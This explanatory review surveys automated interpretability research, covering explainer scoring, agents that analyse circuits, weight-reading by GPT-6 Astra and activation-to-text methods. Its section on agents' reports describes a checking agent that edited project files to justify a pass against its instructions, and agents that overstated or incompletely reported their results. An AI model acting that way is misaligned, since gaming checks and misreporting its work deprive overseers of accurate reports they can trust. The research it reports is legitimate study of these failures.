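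Averages over many features were steadier, so it makes sense to compare two explainers on the same features and passages, as Choi and colleagues did. Comparing numbers across papers is much riskier. On one subject model, the average simulation score ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 depending on the source of the text, a spread more than twice the gap between Transluce's explainer and its human expert. The study provides little evidence about the effect of capability, because both its explainers were small, cheap models.

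### What a high score can hide

In the Tokyo example, "city names" scored lower than "Japanese cities" only because the text happened to mention Paris. Without that token, both descriptions would score a perfect 1. Huang and colleagues argue that OpenAI's scores had this weakness, because each was based on five excerpts where the neuron fired most strongly and five random ones. They imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is labeled "2000 and 2001". The mistake would probably show only if "2001" appeared in one of the five random excerpts. If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the chance of that is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5 percent.

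To see how often such mistakes occur, they took 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-4 explanations that scored at least 0.8 and tested them on sentences chosen to expose errors. Only 64 percent of the phrases that fitted an explanation made the neuron fire, and the explanations covered half of the phrases that did make it fire. For example, a "days of the week" neuron fired on "Wednesday" and "Philadelphia" but not on "Thursday". Within this high-scoring group, a higher score didn't go with greater accuracy (the correlation was −0.1). The test is severe because it counts any activation above zero, whereas OpenAI claimed only to explain the strongest activations.

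Huang and colleagues also tested whether the labels identify neurons that affect the output. They used GPT-4's labels to choose neurons for a concept such as location, then applied activation patching to them. On most tasks this worked about as well as patching neurons chosen at random. Choosing neurons whose activations tracked the relevant words worked far better, so the layers did contain neurons with an effect, but choosing by label missed them. Even then, changing the answer took hundreds of neurons, and they found no task on which a single neuron was enough.

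A label can also be accurate without showing anything the subject model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of trained models with random numbers of the same average and spread. They trained SAEs on the resulting networks and had Llama 3.1 70B label the features. Fuzzing scores for the random and trained networks were similar in the largest model, which has 6.9 billion weights, but differed more in small models.

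This can happen because a random network still passes on information about which word it received. Its features tend to fire on one token or a few, and a label such as "the word 'stop'" can correctly describe such a feature. When Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random code every time it appeared, the scores fell to near chance. They could distinguish trained networks from random ones by counting the different tokens that make a feature fire. This count rises in the later layers of trained networks, as features become more abstract, but not in those of random networks.

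The scores can detect some failures. When Paulo and colleagues used a random SAE on a trained subject model, the median fuzzing score was 0.55, compared with about 0.76 for a trained SAE and 0.51 for descriptions assigned at random. But almost any explainer can easily label a feature that fires on one word. If a test set contains many such features, strong and weak explainers will get similar averages even if they differ on the harder ones.

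### Explainer, metric or component?

When a component has a simple description, explainers usually find it. Atkinson and Feucht report a test of SASC, a 2023 method in which a language model summarises the phrases that activate a component most. The test used artificial components whose correct descriptions were known, and SASC recovered 88 percent of those descriptions. With a restricted set of texts or a lot of added noise, it still recovered about 67 percent. These figures may overstate the method's accuracy, because the phrases came from the same dataset as the correct descriptions.

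Many real components are harder to describe. Parkhamchuk and Payne grouped their features by how much of their activity falls on a single token. For features with at least half their activity on one token, the best description from any of the three methods scored 92 percent on average. For features with less than a tenth, the average was 77 percent. They take this as weak evidence that the features themselves are the main limit, but their results with human experts suggest at least as strongly that the metric is. If the experts' descriptions were more accurate and still scored 16 points below Delphi's, then a limit on scores doesn't show a limit on what an explainer can understand.

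The metric therefore looks like the main reason that recent comparisons show so little difference between explainers, at least for features. For neurons, the neuron itself also seriously limits the scores. Explainers can still improve, as Transluce showed through training, but these scores are a poor guide to how much better explainers improve understanding. They are also weak evidence about today's best models, because GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Haiku 4.5 are all well behind the frontier of late 2026. A much stronger explainer might find patterns in the diffuse features that these models missed.

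No explainer could describe some features well from only the passages where they fire. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15 percent of the features they examined are better described by what they make the subject model write next. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes Gemma 2 9B produce words about reputation but has no simple pattern in its inputs. They scored such features by intervening on them and checking whether the description matched the resulting text. Features with low scores on fuzzing, an input-based test, did slightly better on this one than other features did, so fuzzing was the wrong test for some features that had looked inexplicable. A fairer way to test whether capability still helps would be to have weak and strong explainers predict the results of interventions, or describe components whose function researchers already know.

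## Can AI agents explain circuits?

Researchers have worked out what each component does in a few circuits, so they can compare an agent's answers with their own. Circuits also suit agents because agents can run interventions, not just label the text on which a component fires. In tests published in 2026, agents described many components correctly, but they seemed to get most of these answers from a first look at the data. They were much less reliable at designing, running and interpreting the experiments that would show whether an answer was right.

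### How an agent works

Researchers at MIT developed the idea in two projects. In FIND, a 2023 benchmark, an AI system has to describe a hidden function that it can study only by choosing inputs and looking at the outputs. MAIA, a 2024 agent, generates and edits pictures to find out what makes a neuron in an image model fire. Three researchers who worked on both projects later joined Haklay and colleagues in building an agent for circuits in language models.

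This agent, which runs on Claude Opus 4.1, studies one component at a time. It starts with some initial measurements on the example prompts, and it can call four tools:

- **Attention patterns** show which earlier tokens an attention head draws on.
- **The logit lens** converts a component's output into the words that the output most favours.
- **Activation patching** tests whether the component affects the model's answer.
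- **Token positions** number the tokens in a prompt, so that the agent can aim the other tools.

In each round, the agent reads the latest results, writes several hypotheses to explain them, and requests experiments to tell the hypotheses apart, giving a reason for each experiment. It can write its own prompts. When it reaches an answer, it stops and writes a short description of what the component does. The later grouping of components uses these descriptions alone.

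In one run, the agent studied head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 Small on sentences such as the one about Mary and John, where the model must name the person receiving the drink. Initial measurements showed that the head attended mostly to the person who wasn't giving anything. The agent considered whether the head attends to the recipient of a gift, to anyone who isn't acting, or just to a name in a certain position. It tried other verbs ("Sarah talked to"), reversed the order of the names and added a third person. It concluded that the head attends to the human recipient and promotes that person's name, and that removing the head's contribution lowers the probability of the right name by 0.08 to 0.16. The researchers who discovered the circuit had called this a "name mover" head, which copies the recipient's name to the end of the sentence, so the two accounts largely agree.

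### Six published circuits

Haklay and colleagues tested the agent on circuits from six published analyses, ranging from 8 attention heads that complete an acronym to 64 heads in LLaMA-7B that track which object is in which box. GPT-5 judged the agent's descriptions by matching each one to a published description. The agent made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 for each component it analysed. Its descriptions agreed fairly well with the published ones, though rarely perfectly.

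A much simpler system did about as well. Claude received the tools' output on 10 prompts, including patching results for randomly chosen pairs of prompts, and described the component in a single pass, with no chance to follow up. Either the agent learned little from its extra experiments, or the comparison couldn't measure what it learned. Haklay and colleagues stress the second possibility. An agent that tests its hypothesis on new kinds of sentence has better grounds for its description than one that guesses, but both receive the same score if they match the published answer.

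The published answers were also doubtful in places, so an agent could lose marks for describing a head accurately. Earlier researchers had described one head in Pythia-160M, another small model, as a "previous-token head". The agent didn't consistently find that pattern, so Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42 percent of cases. The original analysis of the box-tracking circuit lists 40 heads as fetching the right object, but in further tests on 500 examples, several of them didn't clearly do this.

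### Did the agent remember the answers?

The indirect-object circuit, which completes the sentence about Mary and John, is one of the best-known results in the field. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about it without providing any data, Claude listed the heads by layer and number, correctly naming all three name movers and all four heads that suppress the repeated name. GPT-5, which served as the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit.

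Nothing in the agent's work made this obvious. Claude never mentioned recognising the task, it mostly avoided the original paper's terms, and its descriptions didn't match the published ones perfectly. On the box-tracking task, Claude said it didn't know the published result but guessed a broadly similar mechanism. A model can complete these simple tasks in only a limited number of ways, so a good guess is fairly easy.

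To find out how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted its data on the indirect-object task. They shuffled each tool's results and mixed the shuffled version with the real one:

shown result = (1 − α) · real result + α · shuffled result

At α = 0 the agent sees the real data, and at α = 1 it sees only shuffled data. An agent reciting from memory would do equally well at every level. For both the agent and the one-shot version, accuracy hardly changed up to about α = 0.7 and then fell sharply, so both used the data. Accuracy may have held steady at first because the real pattern was still visible. If a head's true attention to "Mary" is 0.8 and the shuffled value is 0.02, an even mixture still shows 0.41, which may be enough to make "Mary" stand out. Claude could also have used its memory to make sense of the weakened signal. Haklay and colleagues conclude only that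 memory can't explain the whole result.

### Swapping weights

Haklay and colleagues also devised a measure that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should leave the model's output nearly unchanged. A head has one set of weights that determines where it looks (written KQ) and another that determines what information it passes on (OV). The researchers swap each set separately and measure how far the model's predictions move. The distance between heads *h*₁ and *h*₂ is

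dist(*h*₁, *h*₂) = ½ ( √JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV )

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when the predictions before and after the swap are identical and grows as they differ.

They then check whether the heads in each group are closer to one another than to heads in other groups. For one head, let *a* be its average distance to the rest of its group and *b* its average distance to the nearest other group. Its silhouette score is (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*). If *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.4, for example, the score is 0.5. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table gives the average score over all heads for five of the six tasks.

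| Circuit | Random groups | Human experts | Agent, average | Agent, best run | One-shot, average | One-shot, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.21 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
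| Box tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.08 |

On average, the agent's groups were better than random and usually worse than the experts'. The results varied a lot from run to run, and on acronyms the best run beat the experts. A researcher can therefore use the measure to pick the most coherent grouping from several runs without knowing the right answer. Picking the best run this way didn't help with box tracking, the largest circuit, where even the best run fell far short of the experts.

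The measure tests only which heads belong together, so the score would stay the same if an agent swapped the descriptions of two groups. Its agreement with the published groupings also varied, with a rank correlation of 0.74 for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small but only 0.03 for the one in Pythia-160M.

### Circuits built from known programs

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) reduced the problems of memory and doubtful labels by using models that carry out known programs. The models come from an existing collection. Its makers compiled short programs into small transformers, then retrained them to make their weights look more natural. Each component kept its function, so the program shows what every component does. Khan and colleagues annotated 163 components in 84 of these circuits, leaving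 out two indirect-object tasks that an agent might remember.

One model reads a sequence of letters and gives, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For "c, x, a" it outputs 0, 1/2 and 1/3. Its first component marks each "x", and its second averages the marks.

The researchers' agent, HyVE, inspects a component, proposes a hypothesis, and then plans and codes an intervention to test it. If the test refutes the hypothesis, the agent tries again, up to three times. It sees a list of five role tags only at the end, and chooses one. One tag, for example, is "indicator", for the component that marks each "x". Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with four models. In the table, values in the first three rows and the last row range from 0 to 1. Two human raters scored the test plans for a sample of 17 components on a scale from 0 to 2.

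| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role tags | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Quality of descriptions | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct account of the whole task | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Soundness of test plans (0–2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Code that ran without error | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

The tags are the easiest part, since an agent that called every component a "mapper", the most common role, would get 44 percent right. The description scores show more clearly how far the agents are from reliable. Even the best model scored 0.59, on a scale where a partly correct description earns half a point.

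Khan and colleagues also rated whether each hypothesis followed from what the agent had observed. The three stronger models averaged 1.94 out of 2, so they rarely proposed a mechanism without support in the data. They failed more often at testing their hypotheses. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, but nearly half of its code failed to run, often because of programming errors such as mismatched array shapes. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its plans were weaker. Some plans tested only part of a hypothesis. In a circuit for detecting spam words, for instance, an agent proposed that a component combined information from earlier tokens, then planned an experiment that did not test this.

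Removing the testing stage made surprisingly little difference to the quality of the agents' descriptions. Gemini's score fell from 0.59 to 0.53, Claude's from 0.58 to 0.51, and GPT-5.4's and Qwen's by only 0.01 each. Together with the one-shot result from Haklay and colleagues, this suggests that most of the agents' accuracy comes from their first guess. Anyone relying on the descriptions still needs the tests to tell good guesses from bad ones.

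The need for tests was clearer in a naturally trained model. Khan and colleagues gave HyVE a circuit of 10 components that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. The circuit was published after the reported training cutoffs of the models they tested. Human raters judged eight of Claude's descriptions correct and two partly correct. GPT-5.4 had six correct, three partly correct and one wrong. Gemini, which had written the best descriptions of the small models, had one correct and seven wrong. Some components produce output that looks like the answer under the logit lens, but intervening on them has little effect. Gemini often treated that resemblance as evidence that the component was responsible for the answer.

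### Finding the right feature

In all these experiments, people told the agent which components to study. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system that also looks for components itself. One agent collects prompts in several categories, such as different languages, and uses statistical tests to find features that respond much more strongly to one category than to the rest. A language model then screens the candidates and rejects nearly all of them, keeping 6 of 3,394 for Semitic languages.

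A second agent explains the features that remain. It writes sentences that should make a feature fire and others that shouldn't, measures the feature's response, and revises its description. This can correct serious mistakes. For example, one feature in Gemma 2 2B responds to informal French, but its one-shot label mentioned only expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting. The revised description included the French.

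Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised description ranked first for 64 percent of features with GPT-4o mini, 79 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83 percent with Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures are weaker evidence for the value of revision than they look, because the agent made up to four revisions and each was ranked separately against a single original. If all five descriptions were equally good, a revision would still rank first 80 percent of the time. By that standard, GPT-4o mini's revisions were worse than its originals, and the two stronger models' revisions were about as good as their originals.

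The search for components has stronger support. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando applied it to neurons in a small model trained on Python code, in which human researchers had found four neurons involved in closing quotation marks. Their analysis took about one researcher-day. The system found two of the four in under two minutes. It missed one because that neuron fires on both single and double quotation marks, and the search selects neurons that respond differently to different categories.

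Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, set a harder search problem for ten newer agents. In each of 20 tasks, an agent received a concept, such as cats, tax filing or the Portuguese language, and had to find the best match among 131,072 features in one layer of Gemma-2-9B-IT. It could write test texts and see which features fired on them, and then had to submit one feature. Tan and colleagues scored each choice in three ways:

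- **Rank** measures how strongly the feature fires on the concept compared with the rest of the dictionary. The reference feature that the researchers chose scores 100.
- **Activation** measures how well the feature separates texts about the concept from other texts, including confusing ones. A perfect separation scores 100.
- **Steering** measures whether adding the feature's direction to the model's activations makes the model write about the concept.

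For steering, GPT-4o rates from 0 to 4 how far an output expresses the concept. If *T* is the average rating with the feature added, and *T*₀ is the higher of the ratings with nothing added and with a random direction added, then

steering score = 100 × max(0, (*T* − *T*₀) / 4)

Moonshot's Kimi K3 had the highest overall score among the agents at 65.8, just ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 65.4. The reference features scored 85.6. The best agent score on activation was close to the reference score (92.9 against 98.9), but the best on steering was much lower (31.5 against 57.8).

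The steering gap is weaker evidence about the agents' skill than it seems, because the agents had no tool for steering. They could see only where a feature fired, and had to submit it without seeing how it affected the output. The reference features also had an advantage on activation, since the researchers had used the evaluation texts when choosing them. Even so, they weren't always the best features. On property listings, two features that agents chose steered the model more than twice as strongly as the reference, although they also garbled many of the model's answers.

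The agents' records give better evidence of where their reasoning failed. Claude Opus 5 found a feature that fired on sentences about cats, tried it on "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", and rightly rejected it when it fired on those too. But in two other cases, an agent ran the right test and misread the result. On the Portuguese task, Claude Opus 5 wrote matching sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and English, then submitted a feature that responded more strongly to the English sentence (4.50) than to the Portuguese one (3.81). Adding that feature produced no Portuguese. GLM-5.2, looking for a feature for clinical symptoms, tested one on a medical history that mentioned no symptoms and dismissed its very strong response as negligible.

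### Agents' reports of their own experiments

A person who reads only an agent's final report can miss this kind of mistake. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) examined 30 interpretability projects, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people. They built a checking agent, MechEvalAgent, that compares each report with the project's plan and data and reruns the code.

In one project, an agent tried to explain the indirect-object circuit and reported that its result "strongly supports" its account. Its own output showed that the circuit retained −4.2 percent of the model's performance, when a good circuit should retain most of it. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent may have been repeating what it remembered of the published result. In another project, an agent claimed to have found the circuit that handles unanswerable questions, although removing this circuit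 had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components. A third agent evaluated its acronym circuit on only the first 20 examples and didn't mention this, so a reader couldn't have known that it had left out the rest. Its score would have been higher on the full dataset (0.72 instead of 0.66), so the omission doesn't look like an attempt to improve the result.

Such problems were common. Of the 30 projects, 80 percent had at least one failure of coherence, such as a conclusion the evidence didn't justify, and 93 percent had at least one failure of reproducibility. These figures don't show that agents are less careful than people, because they combine both groups' projects. Some of the people's projects had missing code or a file that wouldn't open.

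MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 problems that human experts found, and 51 others that the experts had missed. It depended heavily on being able to run the code. It agreed with the experts on 81 percent of judgements about reproducibility, but a version that could read only the final report agreed on 26 percent. This was partly because the report-only version tended to mark projects as failing. MechEvalAgent also needed supervision, because in early runs it sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues had to restrict its access.

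### Which skills improve with a stronger model?

Stronger models are better at interpreting initial observations. Qwen3-Coder, by far the weakest of the four models that ran HyVE, scored 1.41 out of 2 for basing its hypotheses on the data, compared with 1.94 for the others. It solved a quarter of the tasks, while the others solved between 63 and 83 percent. Models should also make fewer programming errors as they get better at coding, and Khan and colleagues think simpler tools would prevent some of these errors even with current models.

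The evidence is much weaker for testing a hypothesis and interpreting the result. Among the three stronger models, the best planner was the worst at getting code to run, and the one that did best on small circuits did worst on the real one. Claude Opus 5, a newer model than any of these, still misread its own measurements. Tan and colleagues found that, across four of their agents, a general index of model capability had a rank correlation of 0.8 with overall scores but only 0.4 with steering scores. Four agents are too few to settle much, since a random ordering would produce a correlation of at least 0.8 one time in six. These studies predate the strongest models of late 2026, which might do better.

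Whether an agent tests its ideas depends partly on the procedure people give it. Khan and colleagues compared HyVE with Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both. Claude Code received the same information but could choose its own procedure. Both identified what the circuits computed with 77 percent accuracy. But Claude Code ran an intervention in only 15 of 31 cases. In 12 others it relied on observation alone, and in the remaining 4 it inferred the answer from the example inputs and outputs without loading the model.

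## Can a frontier model read another network's weights?

Agents that study circuits learn about a model mainly by running it on example prompts, so they can miss behaviour that the examples never trigger. Because weights determine what a model does on every input, an explainer that could read them directly might find harmful behaviour without first guessing what triggers it. Takehi and colleagues at MIT tested how well GPT-6 Astra can read weights. Astra recognised very small networks from their weights alone, but it failed to find an unwanted behaviour in a language model this way. Its best-known success, repairing a different language model, depended on running that model.

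### Recognising a game from its weights

The Breakout network that Astra recognised was one of four. The others play Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway, all on a 10-by-10 grid. Astra received their weights as text, again without tools, and named every game correctly.

The layout of the first layer makes this easier than it sounds. Each cell of the grid has five inputs, and the prompt labels them by role, such as "agent" or "moving objects". That makes 500 inputs, each connected to 32 neurons, so 16,000 of the 17,253 weights belong to the first layer. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, turned them into pictures with three lines of code:

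1. Take the 32 weights that leave one input, such as "agent in the bottom left cell".
2. Square them, add them up and take the square root. With two weights instead of 32, a cell with 0.6 and −0.8 would score 1, and a cell with 0.06 and −0.08 would score 0.1.
3. Repeat this for every cell to make a map for "agent", then make a map for each of the other roles.

In the Breakout network, the "agent" map shows a horizontal line along the bottom, where the player's paddle moves. In the Pac-Man network, the "moving objects" map shows the maze. These patterns appear because training adjusts a first-layer weight only when its input is active. The Breakout paddle never leaves its row, so training never adjusts the "agent" weights for higher cells.

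Goedecke thinks a person who saw the maps without titles could name at least three of the games. When a commenter objected that the games weren't so obvious, Goedecke attributed this to unfamiliarity with the toy games researchers use. Goedecke accepts that computing the maps without running code is "superhuman mental mathematics". The labels are a more serious limitation, because neurons in a real model don't come with labels.

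Astra also identified what three small diffusion models draw. A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise step by step. These three draw a circle, a square and a triangle, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*GPT-6 Astra爆改Qwen大脑*, 2026). Maier (*Weight-Space Programming*, 2026) points out that the last layer connects neurons to pixels, so its weights are already close to pictures of the shape. Astra drew outlines, although the models produce filled shapes, so it recognised the shapes without working out exactly what the networks do.

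Astra is good at finding pictures in lists of numbers. In *What Did Astra See?*, Eam and Skye (2026) gave it the raw colour values of a playing card as a single list, without the image's width or height or any hint that it was a card. Astra guessed the jack of spades, and guessed it again after they changed the width from 100 pixels to 94. This skill could account for much of its success with the games and shapes. But explaining a larger network would require following a computation from layer to layer, which this skill doesn't involve.

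### How capable does the reader have to be?

A much smaller model can also recognise the games. *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (Willison, 2026) tests the same prompts on a 17-gigabyte model that Willison considers close to the leading proprietary models of 2025.

| Game | Answer | Stated confidence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | Correct | 72% | 46 minutes |
| Pong | Correct | 75% | 65 minutes |
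| Breakout | Correct | 88% | 52 minutes |

It was still working on Freeway when Willison published. The model came out in August 2026, months before the experiments, so it couldn't have learned the answers from them.

Capability seems to matter more across a wider range of weight-reading and editing tasks. Downes (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, reports that Lex Toumbourou tried several of these tasks and found that Claude Fable 5.2 did much better than Claude Opus 5.5.

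Even the laptop model has about 1.6 million times as many weights as the networks it recognised, so these results support the easiest version of the bootstrapping argument, in which a strong model explains a far weaker one. They don't show how quickly this ability declines as the two models get closer in size.

### From toy networks to language models

Larger subjects also required a different method. In *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, Honnibal (2026) lists what Astra could use in each experiment. The table covers the reading tests.

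| Subject | Weights | What Astra could use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game networks | 17,000 | Weights as text | 4 of 4 games |
| Diffusion models | 24,000 | Weights as text | 3 of 3 shapes |
| Small language models | 7.2 million | Python, without running the model | 3 of 3 languages |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | Python, without running the model | Failed |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | Python and attention patterns | 3 of 3 pairs |

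Astra can't read a language model as text, because even at one token per weight the Gemma model would fill 270 million tokens. It wrote programs to analyse the weights instead, as a human researcher would. Honnibal objects that Takehi and colleagues present the two methods as a single ability, so readers may assume that Astra repaired a language model just by looking at its numbers. Willison also thinks the two methods should be treated separately. The objection is more about the presentation than the data, since Takehi and colleagues released full logs, including every prompt and every program Astra ran.

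The three small language models were trained on Python code, English, and Japanese in Roman letters. Takehi and colleagues removed the layers that connect each model to characters, and Astra still matched model to language in all six attempts, though its stated confidence was only 0.48 to 0.62. Guessing among three options for each model would get all three right one time in 27, and repeat attempts on the same models add little evidence.

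Astra did better when it had to find the same models' copying heads, the attention heads that reproduce earlier text. Its list exactly matched the measured heads in all three models. This is the best evidence in the study that Astra can learn how a trained language model works from its weights, because Astra identified a mechanism and its answer was checked against measurements of the models. Maier notes that Astra used a method that human researchers had already published, which counts against the suggestion that it surpassed people. But an explainer that reliably applies known methods would still relieve the shortage of labour.

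The Gemma test came closest to a safety problem. Takehi and colleagues asked Astra to identify a sycophantic version of Gemma 3, one that told users what they wanted to hear. Astra failed in all four attempts when it had only the weights. They then let it see the model's attention patterns on up to 16 texts of its choice, but not the model's answers, and it picked the sycophantic version in all three pairs. Guessing would do that one time in eight, so even this success is weak evidence.

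### Repairing Qwen

Editing a network can test whether an explainer has understood it. In one experiment, Astra received the 172,000 weights of a network that drives a simulated car, together with a recording of one failure. The car had to back up before jumping a ramp, but had failed in all 256 attempts. Without tools, Astra changed 3.5 percent of the weights, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test runs.

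A working edit doesn't prove that Astra understood the old weights, because Astra might have added a rule of its own. It can do that, since it wrote a Breakout network starting from zeros that averaged 517 points, while one trained by Takehi and colleagues averaged 25. Maier describes this as designing a program and turning it into weights, which is a different skill from reading weights that came from training.

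In the best-known experiment, Takehi and colleagues asked Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, better at mathematics. They let Astra use Python and 50 batches of test runs. Qwen often repeated the same lines until it ran out of space, without giving an answer. *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) explains the repair step by step.

Astra wrote four short pieces of productive reasoning and a looping version of each. It ran all eight texts through Qwen and subtracted the average activation on the productive texts from the average on the looping ones. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction *u* that the activations move along when Qwen loops.

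Every neuron has a list of output weights *w*, which it adds to the activations in proportion to how strongly it fires. The product *u*·*w* measures how far the neuron pushes towards looping. Astra changed the output weights to

*w* − α(*u*·*w*)*u*

If *u*·*w* is 0.5, an α of 1 reduces the push to 0, and an α of 6 reverses it to −2.5. Astra's final edit used an α of 6 for 64 neurons in each of two layers. Each neuron has 1,024 output weights, so the edit changed 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights, or 0.016 percent of the model.

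Franzen (2026), in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*, gives the results:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that hit the length limit | 93.0% | 33.1% |

Takehi and colleagues acknowledge that the edit removed an obstacle and didn't teach Qwen any mathematics. They repeated the experiment on Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops. Its MATH-500 score rose only from 6.8 percent to 7.7 percent at best.

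Qwen's makers warn that the model tends to loop in its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, and they had already dealt with this more simply by leaving that mode off by default. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports that the unedited model scores between 44 and 52 percent with thinking off. In another replication with thinking off, the edit lowered the model's score from 45.8 to 43.6 percent. Takehi and colleagues reply that they chose a reasonable setting in which the model loops, and that turning thinking off doesn't fix the weights. That is a fair defence of the experiment as a test of diagnosis, but the sixfold gain is still a poor measure of the edit's practical value.

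Astra also had help with the diagnosis. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, found that the prompt had listed looping as a possible problem. They also show that the edit is a special case of steering, an established technique. Goedecke likewise thinks a competent researcher would have done the same. Barry replaced Astra's eight-hour search for the right neurons and strength with a standard optimisation method that takes minutes. His method worked as well and changed only an eighth as many weights, although it reused the two layers Astra had chosen.

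Astra's account of the loops still has reasonable support. On practice problems, removing the loop direction from all the neurons in the two layers raised accuracy from about 9 to 33 percent, while an edit along a random direction raised it to only 12.5 percent. But Astra found and tested that direction by running Qwen, much as an interpretability agent would.

### Why large weights can mislead

In the game networks, large weights marked the parts of the grid that mattered. Weight size is a less reliable guide in a language model, where many connections share the same few numbers. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) argue in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that this sharing creates interference weights, which are connections that exist only as a side effect of compression. They suspect that interference weights may be the main obstacle to understanding a whole model from its weights.

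Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found examples in a one-layer model with 2.9 million weights. The model has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and represents each as a list of 256 numbers. One path connects every input token directly to every possible next token. The strength of each connection, called a virtual weight, is the product of two such lists. This path has about 16.8 million connections, but only 2.1 million numbers determine their strengths, so training can't set each strength separately.

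As a result, the largest virtual weight from the token "IN" on this path raises the score of "utions" as the next token, even though "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. When the model processes "ACETYLCHOLIN", other paths outweigh this connection and the model correctly predicts "E". Ranking the connections by size would therefore put one that does nothing useful first.

Turner and colleagues can identify such connections by measuring two effects of removing them:

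- **Effectiveness** is how much the model's output probabilities change.
- **Helpfulness** is how much worse its predictions become. If they improve, the connection was harmful.

Ranking by effectiveness moves "utions" far down the list and "E" up to second place. But both measures require running the model on a lot of text, about 537 million tokens for effectiveness. They also leave too many weights to read. Writing out all the virtual weights turns 2.9 million weights into 331 million. Turner and colleagues could discard 70 percent of those with little damage, but that still leaves about 99 million for a one-layer model. They hope a better choice of components would leave fewer.

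Testing every connection in a large model is not feasible. The 30 million features that Anthropic extracted from Claude 3.5 Haiku form about 900 trillion pairs, and Olah and colleagues worry that they will eventually need billions of features. Cammarata is more optimistic and thinks researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of weights. If he is right, the components would be easier to label, but they would still interfere with each other. For example, the connection from "IN" to "utions" links two ordinary tokens whose meanings were already clear.

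An explainer that knows English might reject "utions" on sight, much as Astra used its knowledge of Breakout to interpret a line of large weights. But it would have no such knowledge of unfamiliar features, so it would have to run the subject model to find out which connections between them matter.

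## Can a model translate activations into words?

Running a subject model produces thousands of activations for every token, too many for a person to read. Since 2024, researchers have inserted activations into a language model where a word would go and had it describe them in ordinary language. The descriptions often get the topic right, and at Anthropic they have helped researchers trace strange behaviour to its cause. But they also contain many false details. The best-known method trains a model to write text that identifies an activation, whether or not the text is true.

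### An activation in place of a word

A language model's layers will process any list of numbers of the right length in place of a token, including an activation saved from an earlier run. Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, used this to get descriptions from an ordinary model without any extra training:

1. Run the subject model on a text and save the activation at one layer and token.
2. Give the same model a new prompt, such as "[X] Please repeat the previous message", where [X] is a placeholder.
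3. At an early layer, overwrite the placeholder's activation with the saved one.
4. Let the model write its reply.

If the activation represents Mount Everest, the reply might be "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". The model may have added the words after "Everest" only because they are a likely continuation. To find out, Chen and colleagues compare the probability of each word with and without the inserted activation. If "Everest" has a probability of 0.9 with the activation and 0.1 without it, it scores 0.8. If "attraction" has a probability of 0.7 either way, it scores 0.

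In a test of the method on a text-based game, the model had to identify which of two states an object was in. It got 60 to 80 percent right, about as well as a simple classifier trained on 100 examples.

An ordinary model has never received activations from its middle layers in place of words, so it can easily misread them. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained a model to interpret them, using activations paired with questions and answers. In one example, a user tells an assistant to work a paradox about quantum mechanics into its next reply. The trained model receives activations from the conversation and a question about how the assistant will engage the user. The researchers know the answer because the instruction determines it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, notes that a commercial language model writes both the instructions and the questions. It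 also raises the question of how well the skill carries over to other kinds of information.

### Activation oracles

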